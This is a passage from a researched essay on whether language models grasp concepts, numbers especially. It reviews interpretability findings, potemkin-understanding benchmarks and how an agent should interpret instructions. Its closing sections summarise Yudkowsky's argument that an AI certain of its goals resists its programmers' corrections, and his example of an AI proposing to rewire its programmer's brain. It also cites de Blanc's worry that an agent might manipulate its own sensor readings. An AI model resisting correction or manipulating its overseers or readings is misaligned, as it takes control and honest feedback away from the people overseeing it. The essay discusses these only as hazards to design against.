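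The model adds numbers, months, weekdays and hours with the same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in the relevant part of one layer. They are close to the single shared mechanism that Davies requires for tacit knowledge. They may not be the whole mechanism, because Feucht and colleagues had to make the number features ten times stronger than normal to steer the model's answers reliably.

Other models may rely much less on circles. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma4-12B-it, a model that accepts images, in *Beyond the Readout*. They gave it additions and subtractions, either as text or as pictures of the text. For each combination of operation and format, they searched for 22 directions in the model's activations where swapping two problems' values also swapped the answers. This worked in 69% to 86% of cases. The 11 directions that best matched the periodic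 patterns produced only 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B.

Juan and colleagues also tested whether Gemma represents a number in the same way in text and in pictures. When they took the directions for an operation from one format and used them for the same operation in the other, they recovered only 53% of the effect. After they rotated and rescaled the directions, they recovered 91%. The usual measures of similarity would not have detected this difference, because they compare only how the activations for different numbers relate to one another, and a rotation doesn't change that.

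In another experiment, the researchers isolated 13 directions that had little effect on the digit Gemma was about to write. Suppose the answer is 52, and they replace the values along these directions with those for 57. Gemma still writes 5. In 78% of such cases, the next digit to which it assigned the highest probability was the one from the inserted number, here 7. The model seems to have the whole answer ready before it writes the first digit.

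### Why different models represent numbers alike

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from three families. Each model starts from a fixed vector for every token, and the researchers looked for periodic patterns in the vectors for numbers. All eight models shared the same 63 strongest periods for numbers, but not for a random sample of other tokens. The researchers then designed a probe made of sine waves, which could usually identify a number from its activation in an ordinary English sentence, except in some models' first and last layers. A probe fitted to one layer tended to work on the others.

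Štefánik and colleagues then tried to correct wrong answers by steering the activations towards the pattern for the right answer. With the best choice of layer and steering strength, this fixed up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division. The experiment shows that the pattern affects the models' answers. It doesn't show that models could correct themselves, because the researchers had to know the right answer in advance.

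Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found periods of 2, 5 and 10 even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. A model could pick up the pattern from these frequencies without learning anything useful about last digits.

Fu and colleagues prove that numbers can be represented with a strong periodic pattern that still doesn't reveal their last digit. In a simple version of their example, we represent each number from 0 to 99 by the sum of its digits. The sum tends to rise with the last digit and falls back every ten numbers, so it has a clear period of 10. But the digits of 3, 12, 21 and 30 all add up to 3, so we can't recover the last digit from the sum.

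Researchers trained several kinds of network on the same text and used a probe to read the last digit of numbers from the initial vectors. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect reading scores 100, a transformer (the kind of network behind most current language models) scored 85. An older design called an LSTM scored about 0, although its periodic pattern was even stronger. When they replaced the numbers in each passage with numbers from another, the transformer's score fell to 29. Much of what it learned about last digits must therefore have come from the words around the numbers.

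Models can also develop these patterns by learning to add, depending on how their numbers are split into tokens. In one experiment, long numbers were split into tokens of three digits each. To add 123,456 and 654,789, a model has to compute 456 + 789 = 1245 for the last token, write 245 and carry 1. This amounts to adding modulo 1000, and since 1000 = 2³ × 5³, circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 are useful. Models trained on such sums developed them reliably. When each number and answer fitted into one token, the patterns varied with the training method and the random starting point, and the probe couldn't read off the last digit. In base 15, the useful periods were 3, 5 and 15.

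So the periods depend on our notation as well as on the numbers. Nothing about 82 makes its remainder when divided by 10 more important than its remainder when divided by 7. Bourget made a similar point about people and binary notation. If relying on notation means that a thinker lacks the concept of a number, then most people lack the concepts of all but the smallest numbers.

### Approximate size

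Models also represent a number's approximate size. According to *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), their activations follow a roughly logarithmic scale, on which 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. Size on this scale explained 55% to 63% of the variation in how much the activations for two numbers differed, while the number of digits explained 8% to 15%. This at least resembles the human number sense, which also depends on ratios.

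Yuchi and colleagues estimated a number's size from Mistral-7B's activations with a typical error of about 2% in artificial questions and 19% in scientific papers. Across the models, when two numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing the estimates was no better than guessing which was larger. A single probe worked for both 570 and 5.7 × 10², which suggests that the activations reflect the number itself and not just how it is written. But a probe fitted to only one notation did much worse on the other.

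This is closer to a continuous quantity than the helix is, but like the number sense, it is too imprecise to distinguish the square root of two from 1.4.

### Whether these states represent numbers

The helix isn't a sentence, and it isn't a description in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't specify a condition that 37 meets. If these states represent numbers, the model doesn't have only descriptions of small whole numbers.

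One argument that they do represent numbers appeals to structural correspondence. A map of an underground railway represents the railway partly because the lines on the map connect in the same way as the real ones. Similarly, let θ(a) be the angle for the number a on one of the circles. Ignoring full turns,

θ(a) + θ(b) = θ(a + b)

so adding angles mirrors adding numbers. This could explain how a state can be about a number even though numbers don't cause anything.

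The objection is that correspondence is easy to produce. Suppose we label a hundred pebbles from 0 to 99 and say that two pebbles "add up" to a third when their labels do. The pebbles mirror addition as well as the helix does, but apart from our labels they don't represent anything. The mathematician Max Newman raised a similar problem for Russell in 1928, pointing out that any collection with enough members can be said to have any structure we like.

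Defenders of the argument can reply that only correspondences the system uses should count. Beckmann and Queloz note that any model that predicts text well will contain states correlated with whatever produced the text, so correlation isn't enough. They cite recent proposals that a state represents something only if it helps cause the system's behaviour towards that thing, in a way that explains why the behaviour succeeds. The pebbles don't meet this condition, but the helix does, at least for addition. Shuffling the numbers on it ruined the effect, so Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't have chosen just any correspondence. Llama doesn't seem to use the circle of months, though, to count forward from August.

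Even a correspondence that the model uses doesn't fully determine what its states represent. If a + b = c, then (−a) + (−b) = −c, so states that mirror the addition of 37 and 45 mirror the addition of −37 and −45 equally well. We have to look outside the helix to choose between these readings. The state for 37 arises when the model reads "37" and helps it to write "82", which rules out the negative numbers. The states also seem to represent more than numerals, because Llama treats the word "August" as 8 when it adds. It seems most reasonable to say that such states represent small whole numbers in a form that reflects how people write them.

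The helix is a continuous curve, and its formula gives a value for every real number, including the square root of two. But Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to a hundred whole numbers and used it only for whole numbers. Continuity alone doesn't make GPT-J represent the real numbers, any more than it makes a mercury thermometer represent them. Computers also store activations with limited precision, so a model has only finitely many possible activations, too few to have a different one for each real number, or even for each algebraic number.

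Human brains also have limited precision, so people can't represent the real numbers point by point either. Any person or machine that grasps completeness must do so by reasoning with the axiom. To look for that ability in a model, researchers would have to study its activations while it reasons about upper bounds, not while it adds 37 and 45.

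## Whether language models can use the concepts they define

If grasping a concept means using it correctly, with the right inner structure behind that use, a system that defines a concept correctly should also be able to apply it. Without examining a model's inner structure, researchers can test whether it applies a concept by asking it to define the concept and then giving it a task that requires using it.

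### Why exams work for people

An examiner can usually find out whether a student understands the haiku by asking a few questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, and do so consistently. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question can expose the mistake.

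To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant piece of text as a valid or invalid use of it. One function, f\*, is correct. A keystone is a smallest set S of questions such that, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly therefore understands the concept. But if a model can misinterpret a concept in ways that no person would, it might answer all of these questions correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

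Quus would be an interpretation of this kind. It agrees with plus on any arithmetic exam that uses only numbers below 57. Teachers can ignore it when testing pupils because pupils don't make that mistake, but they can ignore it when testing a machine only if machines don't make it either.

### Potemkin rates

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could use the concept by asking it to say whether an example fitted, produce an example, or edit one so that it fitted or stopped fitting. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme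 and, when asked, agreed that the word didn't rhyme.

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. On a two-way choice, guessing would get half of them wrong, so the researchers double the share to make guessing score 1. The models misclassified 27.5% of the examples, which gives

2 × 0.275 = 0.55

The rates for producing and editing examples were both 0.40. The researchers didn't double these, because a model can't produce a correct sonnet half the time by guessing. The models therefore made fewer mistakes when they classified examples than when they produced or edited them, even though the doubled classification rate, 0.55, is higher than 0.40.

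A model might have a mistaken but consistent idea of a concept, like the student with her 5-8-5 haikus. To check for this, the researchers asked models to produce an example or a non-example and then, in a separate conversation, to say which it was. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means agreement no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 and OpenAI's o3-mini 0.03. The high-scoring models didn't hold one consistent misconception.

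In another test, a model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and marked its own answers. Claude correctly defined second cousins as people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents. It then described two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly called them third cousins, since the closest ancestors they share are great-great-grandparents. But when the researchers showed Claude this answer again, it marked the answer wrong.

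These results describe models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may not do as badly. The comparison with people is also weak, because Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tests. They only give examples of errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Some of the tasks are hard. For one, experts in behavioural science labelled which posts on an online forum showed a given psychological bias, and plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably disagree with them about some posts. People sometimes recite definitions they can't use, as Bourget's philosophy student did.

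The researchers tried to allow for this by counting a model as having passed the keystone only if it both defined the concept and classified several examples correctly. The models that passed this stricter test did only slightly better on further questions. This result is more informative than the rates themselves, because a person who defines a slant rhyme and then recognises several can usually recognise others.

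### Rules for coloured grids

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the same idea to newer models and to rules that the models had to work out themselves. It used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, each row of a 3 × 3 grid contains a grey cell, and the position of that cell determines the colour of the whole row in the output.

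In the usual test, a model only has to produce the output grid. Beger and colleagues added five tasks: writing a program that carries out the rule, judging whether each of five new pairs follows it, making up a new pair, repairing a pair that breaks the rule, and finding an input that would produce a given output. In the example, finding the input means working out where the grey cells were. A model passed a puzzle only if it succeeded at all five tasks, including all five judgments.

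The researchers used 400 public puzzles and 50 new ones they made by hand, and ran every test twice. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved.

| Model | Public: output grid | Public: all five tasks | New: output grid | New: all five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 45.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 64.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 31.0 | 6.0 |
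| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 24.0 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 17.0 | 2.0 |

On the public puzzles, the models' scores fell by 25 to 52 percentage points when they had to pass all five tasks. Part of the drop occurs because each added task is another chance to fail. A model that passed each task 80% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five on only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the puzzles. The models did better than this calculation predicts from their separate scores, because a puzzle that is easy in one task tends to be easy in the others.

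The contradictions are better evidence of a gap between stating a rule and using it. Because each definition was a program, the researchers could run it and compare its output with the model's other answers. They looked at cases where the program reproduced all the original examples but the model made a mistake on another task. The program's output matched the wrong answer in only 21% of these cases on the public puzzles and 17% on the new ones. In the rest, the model had contradicted a rule it had stated correctly.

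A wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program, so these percentages don't measure how often models contradict themselves. But we can use Beger and colleagues' counts to work out how often models went wrong after writing a correct program. On the public puzzles, they misjudged about 7% of pairs, made up wrong pairs about 16% of the time, and worked out wrong inputs about 10% of the time. On the new puzzles, the figures were 19%, 40% and 30%, though these come from only 128 correct programs. So a model that could state the rule could usually use it too, but much less reliably on unfamiliar puzzles.

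Some of the errors are probably slips. The researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks and tested it on them repeatedly. Giving it five different tasks exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while giving it the same task five times did so in 20.2%. Most of these failures would therefore have occurred even if the task had stayed the same. The drop in performance on new puzzles is harder to explain as slips. Queloz and Beckmann point out that when someone succeeds only in routine conditions and fails erratically when conditions change, we take this as evidence that she doesn't understand.

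The study probably underestimates what these models can do, because it mostly used low settings for how much they reason before answering. With no reasoning allowance, Claude's score on the public puzzles fell from 37.6% to 21.8%. We also don't know how well people would do on the five tasks, because the researchers never formally tested people on them. They kept a new puzzle if at least one colleague who hadn't designed it found the right output grid, often after seeing two or three people try. A small set of examples can also fit more than one rule, so a model whose answer the marking program rejected may have followed a different but reasonable rule.

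### Invented physical laws

A model that answers a physics question correctly may have seen the answer in a textbook. To prevent this, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes worlds with different laws. In one, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration, so a cart moves at full speed the instant someone pushes it and stops the instant they let go. In another, everything measurable about a closed system shrinks by 1% per second, including the swing of a pendulum, the temperature of a sealed cup and the speed of a spinning top. A third follows Aristotle's physics, which models' training texts mostly present as a mistake.

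Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts at each world. In each attempt, the model read ten or twelve observations in everyday language, proposed rules to explain them and restated the rules precisely. It then predicted what would happen in new situations and checked its own work for errors. To pass, it had to get the rules, the restatement and every prediction right. The models passed 6 of 15 attempts each in the world of force and velocity and in Aristotle's world, and none in the world where everything shrinks.

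The way they failed in the shrinking world resembles the gap between definition and use. Of 60 numerical predictions, none had a quantity changing in the wrong direction, but 23 had it changing by the wrong amount. The typical mistake was to state correctly that things shrink at a constant rate and then calculate as if energy were the thing that shrinks. To see why this matters, take a weight that swings 10 cm to either side on a spring. After 100 seconds, the new law gives

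10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 cm

In ordinary physics, the energy of a spring is proportional to the square of the swing. If the energy lost 1% per second, the swing would shrink only by the square root of that factor, which gives

10 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 6.1 cm

A model that makes this mistake has the right description of the world but uses the physics it learned in training when it has to produce a number. Physics students do something similar when they state Newton's laws correctly but still think an object needs a push to keep moving.

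These pass rates reflect strict grading. GPT-5.5 stated and applied the law of force and velocity correctly in all five attempts, but failed three of them because it organised its rules badly. Models also failed if they mentioned a forbidden word such as "gravity", even to say that it didn't apply. Five attempts per model in each world are too few to rank the models, and Zhang reports no results for people. The models were more consistently poor at checking their own work. In every world, when an attempt contained an error, the model reported none at least two-thirds of the time.

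### The record in mathematics

If models were as unreliable everywhere as they were on Beger's new puzzles, they should do badly at advanced mathematics, where one misused definition can ruin a long argument. Until recently they did. In July 2025, Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. The best model at the time solved about 5%. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes the set of 43 problems that Epoch published after correcting errors in the original. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this set in September 2026 and later solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. The corrections can't account for a rise of this size.

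FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a computer can check, so a model gets credit for a correct answer even if its reasoning is flawed. New theorems are a stronger test. According to Zhang, OpenAI reported in May 2026 that one of its models had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians helped verify it. The model can't have copied the counterexample from its training text, since nobody had found it before.

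On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, presented in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many come with proofs that a computer has checked. OpenAI says that results without a formal proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). It would be premature to count these results as theorems before other mathematicians have examined them.

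A collection of successful papers also gives no failure rate, so it doesn't refute the findings about potemkins. A model could often misuse a definition, notice most of its mistakes and keep only the attempts that worked. But it would still need to tell good uses of the definition from bad ones. If each step of a 100-step proof had a 99% chance of being right and nothing corrected the errors, the whole proof would be right only about 37% of the time. Models that regularly produce correct long proofs must either apply definitions very reliably or catch most of their errors, perhaps with the help of a checking program. Either way, they have more than the wording of the definitions.

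Mathematics may also suit language models unusually well, because its definitions are exact and a model can often test whether a step works, which it can't do for a slant rhyme or the sunk cost fallacy. The mathematical results come from newer models than those Beger and Zhang tested, and probably from much longer reasoning. Nobody can say how much each difference matters until the same model takes both kinds of test under the same conditions.

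### How a computer checks proofs about the real numbers

The computer-checked proofs use Lean, a proof assistant that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean's main mathematical library uses Cauchy's method, which defines a real number as a class of sequences of fractions that close in on the same point. To add two real numbers, one adds their sequences term by term. The library contains a proof that this construction gives a complete ordered field, so it doesn't assume that the real numbers are complete. It also contains a proof that any two complete ordered fields have the same structure.

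Suppose someone has proved that a < b and b < c, and wants to conclude that a < c. She cites a general theorem that turns proofs of the first two statements into a proof of the third. Lean's checker confirms that the right side of the first statement matches the left side of the second, and that the result has the form the theorem specifies. It checks every step this way, by applying fixed rules to expressions. If we replaced "real number" with "teacup" throughout the library, it would accept the same proofs. The checker manipulates symbols by rules, as the man in Searle's Chinese room does, but nobody is tempted to say that the checker understands the real numbers.

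The checker also doesn't determine which structure a proof is about. If Lean's rules are consistent, everything they prove about the real numbers is also true on an interpretation with only countably many of them, for the same reason as in set theory. And the checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean's library, 1/0 equals 0, because it is convenient for division always to have a value. This causes no contradiction, since the laws of division that need a non-zero denominator include that condition. But a reader who didn't know the convention could misread a theorem, so people still have to check the statements even when Lean checks the proofs.

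A checked proof therefore shows that a theorem follows from the definitions, not that whoever found the proof understands them. But finding a proof is very different from checking one, because the rules allow a vast number of moves at each step and almost none of them help. With just ten options at each of a hundred steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try, so whatever finds the proof must have some way of telling which moves are promising. A language model might do this using a good inner model of the subject or a large stock of half-remembered tricks, and we can't always tell which from the finished proof.

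### From a description to its use

Tests so far have not shown how a model comes to connect a concept's definition with its use. Researchers can study this by teaching a model either the definition or the use and testing it on the other.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots and trained language models on descriptions of them, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". The training included no examples of Pangolin's answers. The researchers then asked the model to answer an English question as Pangolin and checked whether it replied in German. GPT-3 almost never did after training on the same few descriptions repeated many times, but it often acted on the descriptions when each was reworded in 300 ways. Larger models did better. Some models also partly succeeded when the question mentioned only the company that makes Pangolin,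 which required combining two facts from different documents.

GPT-3 seems to have learned something it could act on from reworded versions of a sentence, but only the sentence itself from repetition. This may be because a network can reproduce one sentence by memorising it word for word, but can predict hundreds of versions more efficiently by representing what they have in common.

More recent work also finds that models learn to state answers before they can apply the concepts behind them. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) reports on a model trained on procedures whose outcome depends on completing certain steps in order. After a little training, the model gave the right outcome for 40% of questions like those it had trained on, but for only 2.4% of reworded questions, 1.3% of procedures with a missing or misplaced step, and none of the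 new cases. It had learned to state the outcome without learning what the outcome depended on. It could apply the procedures more widely only after further training.

Models also find it hard to work back from behaviour to a description they have already learned. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), researchers trained models on descriptions of chatbots, then showed them a conversation in which one of the chatbots behaved as described and asked for its name. The models mostly failed, although GPT-4o identified Pangolin from its use of German. They were better at describing how the chatbot behaved, but they could get that from the conversation itself.

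### From examples to a rule

In the opposite kind of experiment, a model learns only from examples and then has to state the rule. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of 19 mathematical functions with meaningless names. One divides a whole number by 3 and rounds down, so 19 becomes 6. No training example contained a definition, but when asked what a function did, the model could often write out the rule. It could also work backwards from an output to an input. The researchers compared its answers with those it gave for the wrong names, to check that it wasn't just naming common functions.

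In another experiment, they trained a model on the distances between "City 50337" and well-known cities at least 2,000 km away. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer questions about its food. This required combining evidence from thousands of separate examples with its existing knowledge of geography. The results were uneven, and the model never learned some of the functions. But when the training worked, the model learned to define something from examples of its use, which is the reverse of what a potemkin would suggest.

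A finite set of examples always fits more than one rule, and a model may learn one its trainers didn't intend. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds. The model began to act in other ways as though it were living in that century. Both "use old names for birds" and "write as someone of that time would" fitted the training examples. The broader rule is in one sense the simpler hypothesis, because it also explains why the names are old.

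Models can sometimes also state rules about their own behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several such experiments. Betley and colleagues trained models to prefer risky choices, and the models described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between options by giving their features set weights, such as how much price should matter compared with size. The model later reported the weights fairly accurately, although it couldn't look back at its choices.

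The most relevant result on inner structure came from Wang and colleagues, who restricted training so that a model could learn the preference for risk only by adding a single fixed direction to its activations. The model still described itself as risk-seeking, so the same small change affected both its behavior and its self-description, as we would expect if one mechanism produced both. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that one direction could reproduce nearly all the effect of such training, but that the directions for different tasks were independent. Another possible explanation is that the direction makes the idea of risk more prominent, which leads the model to choose gambles and use the word "risk" without working out anything about its own choices.

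Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked newer models harder questions, such as whether a particular change to a prompt would alter their final answer. The models had some skill at this but made systematic mistakes even on simple cases. Training improved overall scores in three model families, and some of the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training. But Zeng and colleagues found no consistent sign that the improvement came from better access to the models' own decision processes. A model can learn to predict its behaviour as an outside observer would, so even a correct account of the rule it follows may be a well-supported hypothesis about itself.

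## What this means for following instructions

Someone who tells an AI agent to delete the old log files, the records that programs keep of what they do, has a rough idea of which files she means but hasn't stated a rule. The agent might treat her words as the definition of its goal. It would then choose a meaning for "old", such as older than 30 days, and the task would be done once no such file was left. Or it might treat her words as evidence about what she wants, in which case "older than 30 days" would be a hypothesis that could be wrong.

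The difference between following a fixed description and doing what the user wants matters most when the user objects. If the agent's goal is defined as deleting every file older than 30 days, "No, not those!" gives it no reason to stop, unless stopping on request is another of its goals. If its goal is to do what the user wants, the objection is strong evidence that it has misunderstood.

### Goals as hypotheses

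In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) gave an early account of a system that treats its goals as hypotheses, an approach he called external reference semantics. The system has a description of what it is trying to achieve, but treats that description as an approximation to something outside itself. Rewriting the description would not change what the system ought to achieve, just as deciding that the sky is green would not make it green.

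Yudkowsky's main reason was that a system certain of its goals has a motive to resist correction. Suppose it has three goals and its programmers want to remove one. It predicts that its future self would then pursue only the other two. That future is worse by its present standards, so it tries to stop the programmers. A system that thinks its goals may be mistaken has a reason to let the programmers change them, because they may know better. Alex_Altair's summary, *Creating Friendly AI*, adds that this design becomes necessary once a system can resist such changes.

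Yudkowsky also worked out how much a comment from the programmers should affect such a system. It starts out 90% sure that an action is good. If the action is good, there is only a 0.01% chance that the programmers will mistakenly object to it. If the action is bad, there is a 90% chance that they will object. After an objection, the probability that the action is bad is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.999

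One objection therefore outweighs the system's initial confidence. In the same example, the programmers' silence raises its confidence from 90% to about 95%, because they are more likely to comment on a mistake than on a good action. That inference is only safe if they are paying attention.

He warned that attaching probabilities to goals isn't enough. If the "probabilities" only rise and fall when someone presses a key, the system really has several goals of varying strength, and it may end up pursuing the key presses themselves.

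### Whether to delete or ask

Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.6 to "older than 30 days" and 0.4 to other readings. If it deletes files on the first reading, it gains 10 if that reading is right and loses 50 if it is wrong. The expected result is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14

Asking costs 1, for the interruption, and then lets the agent delete the right files:

−1 + 10 = 9

So the agent should ask before deleting. An agent that treated "older than 30 days" as the definition of its goal would expect to gain 10 by deleting immediately and only 9 by asking first, so it would never ask.

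With these figures, deleting without asking is the better choice only if the agent is more than 59/60 (about 98.3%) sure of its reading. If the harm from a mistake were 5 instead of 50, it would need to be only about 93.3% sure. An agent should therefore ask more readily when a mistake would do more damage. It could also reduce the damage, for example by moving the files to an archive so the user could restore them.

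The calculation assumes that she reads the question and answers it correctly. If she approves whatever the agent proposes, it still takes the original gamble, and the expected result, including the loss from the interruption, is −15. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests were probably harmless, but people who nearly always say yes may stop reading, so an agent that asks about everything can make its questions useless.

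### Where hypotheses are not enough

The agent can also be confidently wrong because it never considered what she meant. Suppose she wanted to delete the logs of an application that the company no longer uses, whatever their age. The agent considers only different ages, and assigns a probability of 0.99 to 30 days and 0.01 to 60 days. It expects to gain 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4 by deleting at once, more than the 9 it expects from asking, so it deletes the wrong files. Solomonoff induction has a similar weakness, since it can't consider anything outside its list of programs.

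A partial remedy is for the agent to reserve some probability for readings of an instruction that it hasn't thought of. If it reserved 2%, it could never be more than 98% sure of any reading, and with these stakes it would always ask. But the right amount to reserve is hard to determine, and an agent that reserved the same amount for every instruction would ask too often.

A deeper problem is that "what she means" is itself a concept that the agent has to hold. If the agent understands it as "whatever she will say yes to", it could meet that standard by asking a leading question. Yudkowsky gives the example of an imaginary programmer who tells an AI to love its parents. The AI prepares to turn the universe into copies of him. When he protests, it mistakes a sign of success for success itself. It decides that its real goal must be to make him satisfied with its goals, and proposes to rewire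 his brain.

Yudkowsky's argument suggests that a machine could avoid this, even though it can only compare one of its descriptions with another, never with her meaning itself. People have no direct access to one another's meanings either. He argues that a thought about the sky is already about the sky, so the system doesn't have to look up what the thought refers to, as long as it distinguishes the sky from its own concept of the sky. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the system's thoughts are about something, and the four views disagree about what that requires.

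The system also has to believe that people's statements are good evidence of what they want. If it learned this from the same people, its trust in them is circular. Yudkowsky accepts the circularity, which does no harm if the people are reliable. But if the system has independent reasons to doubt them, their assurances won't remove the doubt.

### When the system's picture of the world changes

If the company stops keeping separate log files and puts every record into one large database, the phrase "files older than 30 days" no longer applies to anything. An agent with a fixed definition might conclude that it has finished, and an agent with several hypotheses might make the same mistake if they are all about files.

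de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this kind of problem an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of the world, including the kinds of things and states it takes the world to contain. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all. We could define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings instead, since these are available whatever it believes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, because the builder cares about the world and not the readings, and the agent might learn to manipulate the readings.

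He proposes a way to translate the goal. Let U(o) be the value of a state o in the old model, and let φ(o | s) be the probability that a state s in the new model corresponds to o. The value of s is then

U′(s) = sum over all old states o of φ(o | s) × U(o)

To find φ, a program looks for translations in both directions that let each model predict, as accurately as possible, the other's predictions about the effects of actions and what the agent will see.

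De Blanc tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new model with the same end of the old one, and the squares next to the ends with their counterparts. It split the new middle square about equally between the two inner squares of the old model. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as we would hope.

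This is an easy case because the corridor still has a right-hand end. If the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would give the new second square a value of 1 and the new middle square about 0.5. Whether 0.5 is right depends on why someone chose the second square, and neither model contains that information. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and takes too much computation for large ones. An agent that treats its goal as a hypothesis could ask for help, but people would have to understand its new model well enough to answer.

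### Sharing concepts and knowing other people's

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people can't align a system's values with their own until its concepts match theirs. It mentions an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to snow in the background. If someone asked such a system to count the wolves in a forest, it would give a bad answer however obedient it was. The paper also mentions young children, who think a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult might both want to share juice fairly and still disagree about which shares are fair.

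Such differences can go unnoticed because both sides use the same words. Rane and colleagues cite a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine argued that no amount of observed behaviour could settle which. Rane and colleagues conclude that we should judge whether a machine understands us by whether it shares our conceptual structure, not by how well it uses language. But Quine's argument also applies to people, who cooperate without examining one another's conceptual structure. Unlike the ambiguity in Quine's example, the wolf classifier's mistake could be revealed by its behaviour, if it were tested on a picture of a wolf on grass.

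*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants a coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only through a building whose door is unlocked, but she doesn't know this, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows about the door will conclude that she prefers fast food.

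To see how much this assumption matters, suppose the observer starts with four equally likely possibilities: Alice prefers either the bakery or the restaurant, and she either knows about the door or doesn't. She would go to the restaurant in every case except the one where she prefers the bakery and knows how to reach it. After seeing her go to the restaurant, the observer should assign a probability of 1/3 to her preferring the bakery. If it assumed that she knew about the door, it would assign a probability of zero, even after seeing her make the same choice a hundred times.

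The researchers tested the idea with simulated travellers in a grid maze, some of whom didn't recognise the shortcuts. When travellers missed the shortcuts, a program that estimated only their preferences inferred the wrong ones with high confidence, while a program that also estimated what they had noticed inferred the right ones. The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people, whose judgments were much closer to those of the second program.

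This result suggests that an agent might divide up the world quite differently from its users and still follow their instructions, provided that it also had an accurate model of how they divided it up. It could learn some of this as it worked. The successful program's picture of the maze included the shortcuts, but the program allowed for the possibility that the mistaken traveller didn't know about them. *Alignment Games* (2026) offers a method for people and AI systems to find and repair differences in their concepts during a task.

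### Numbers that people don't mean literally

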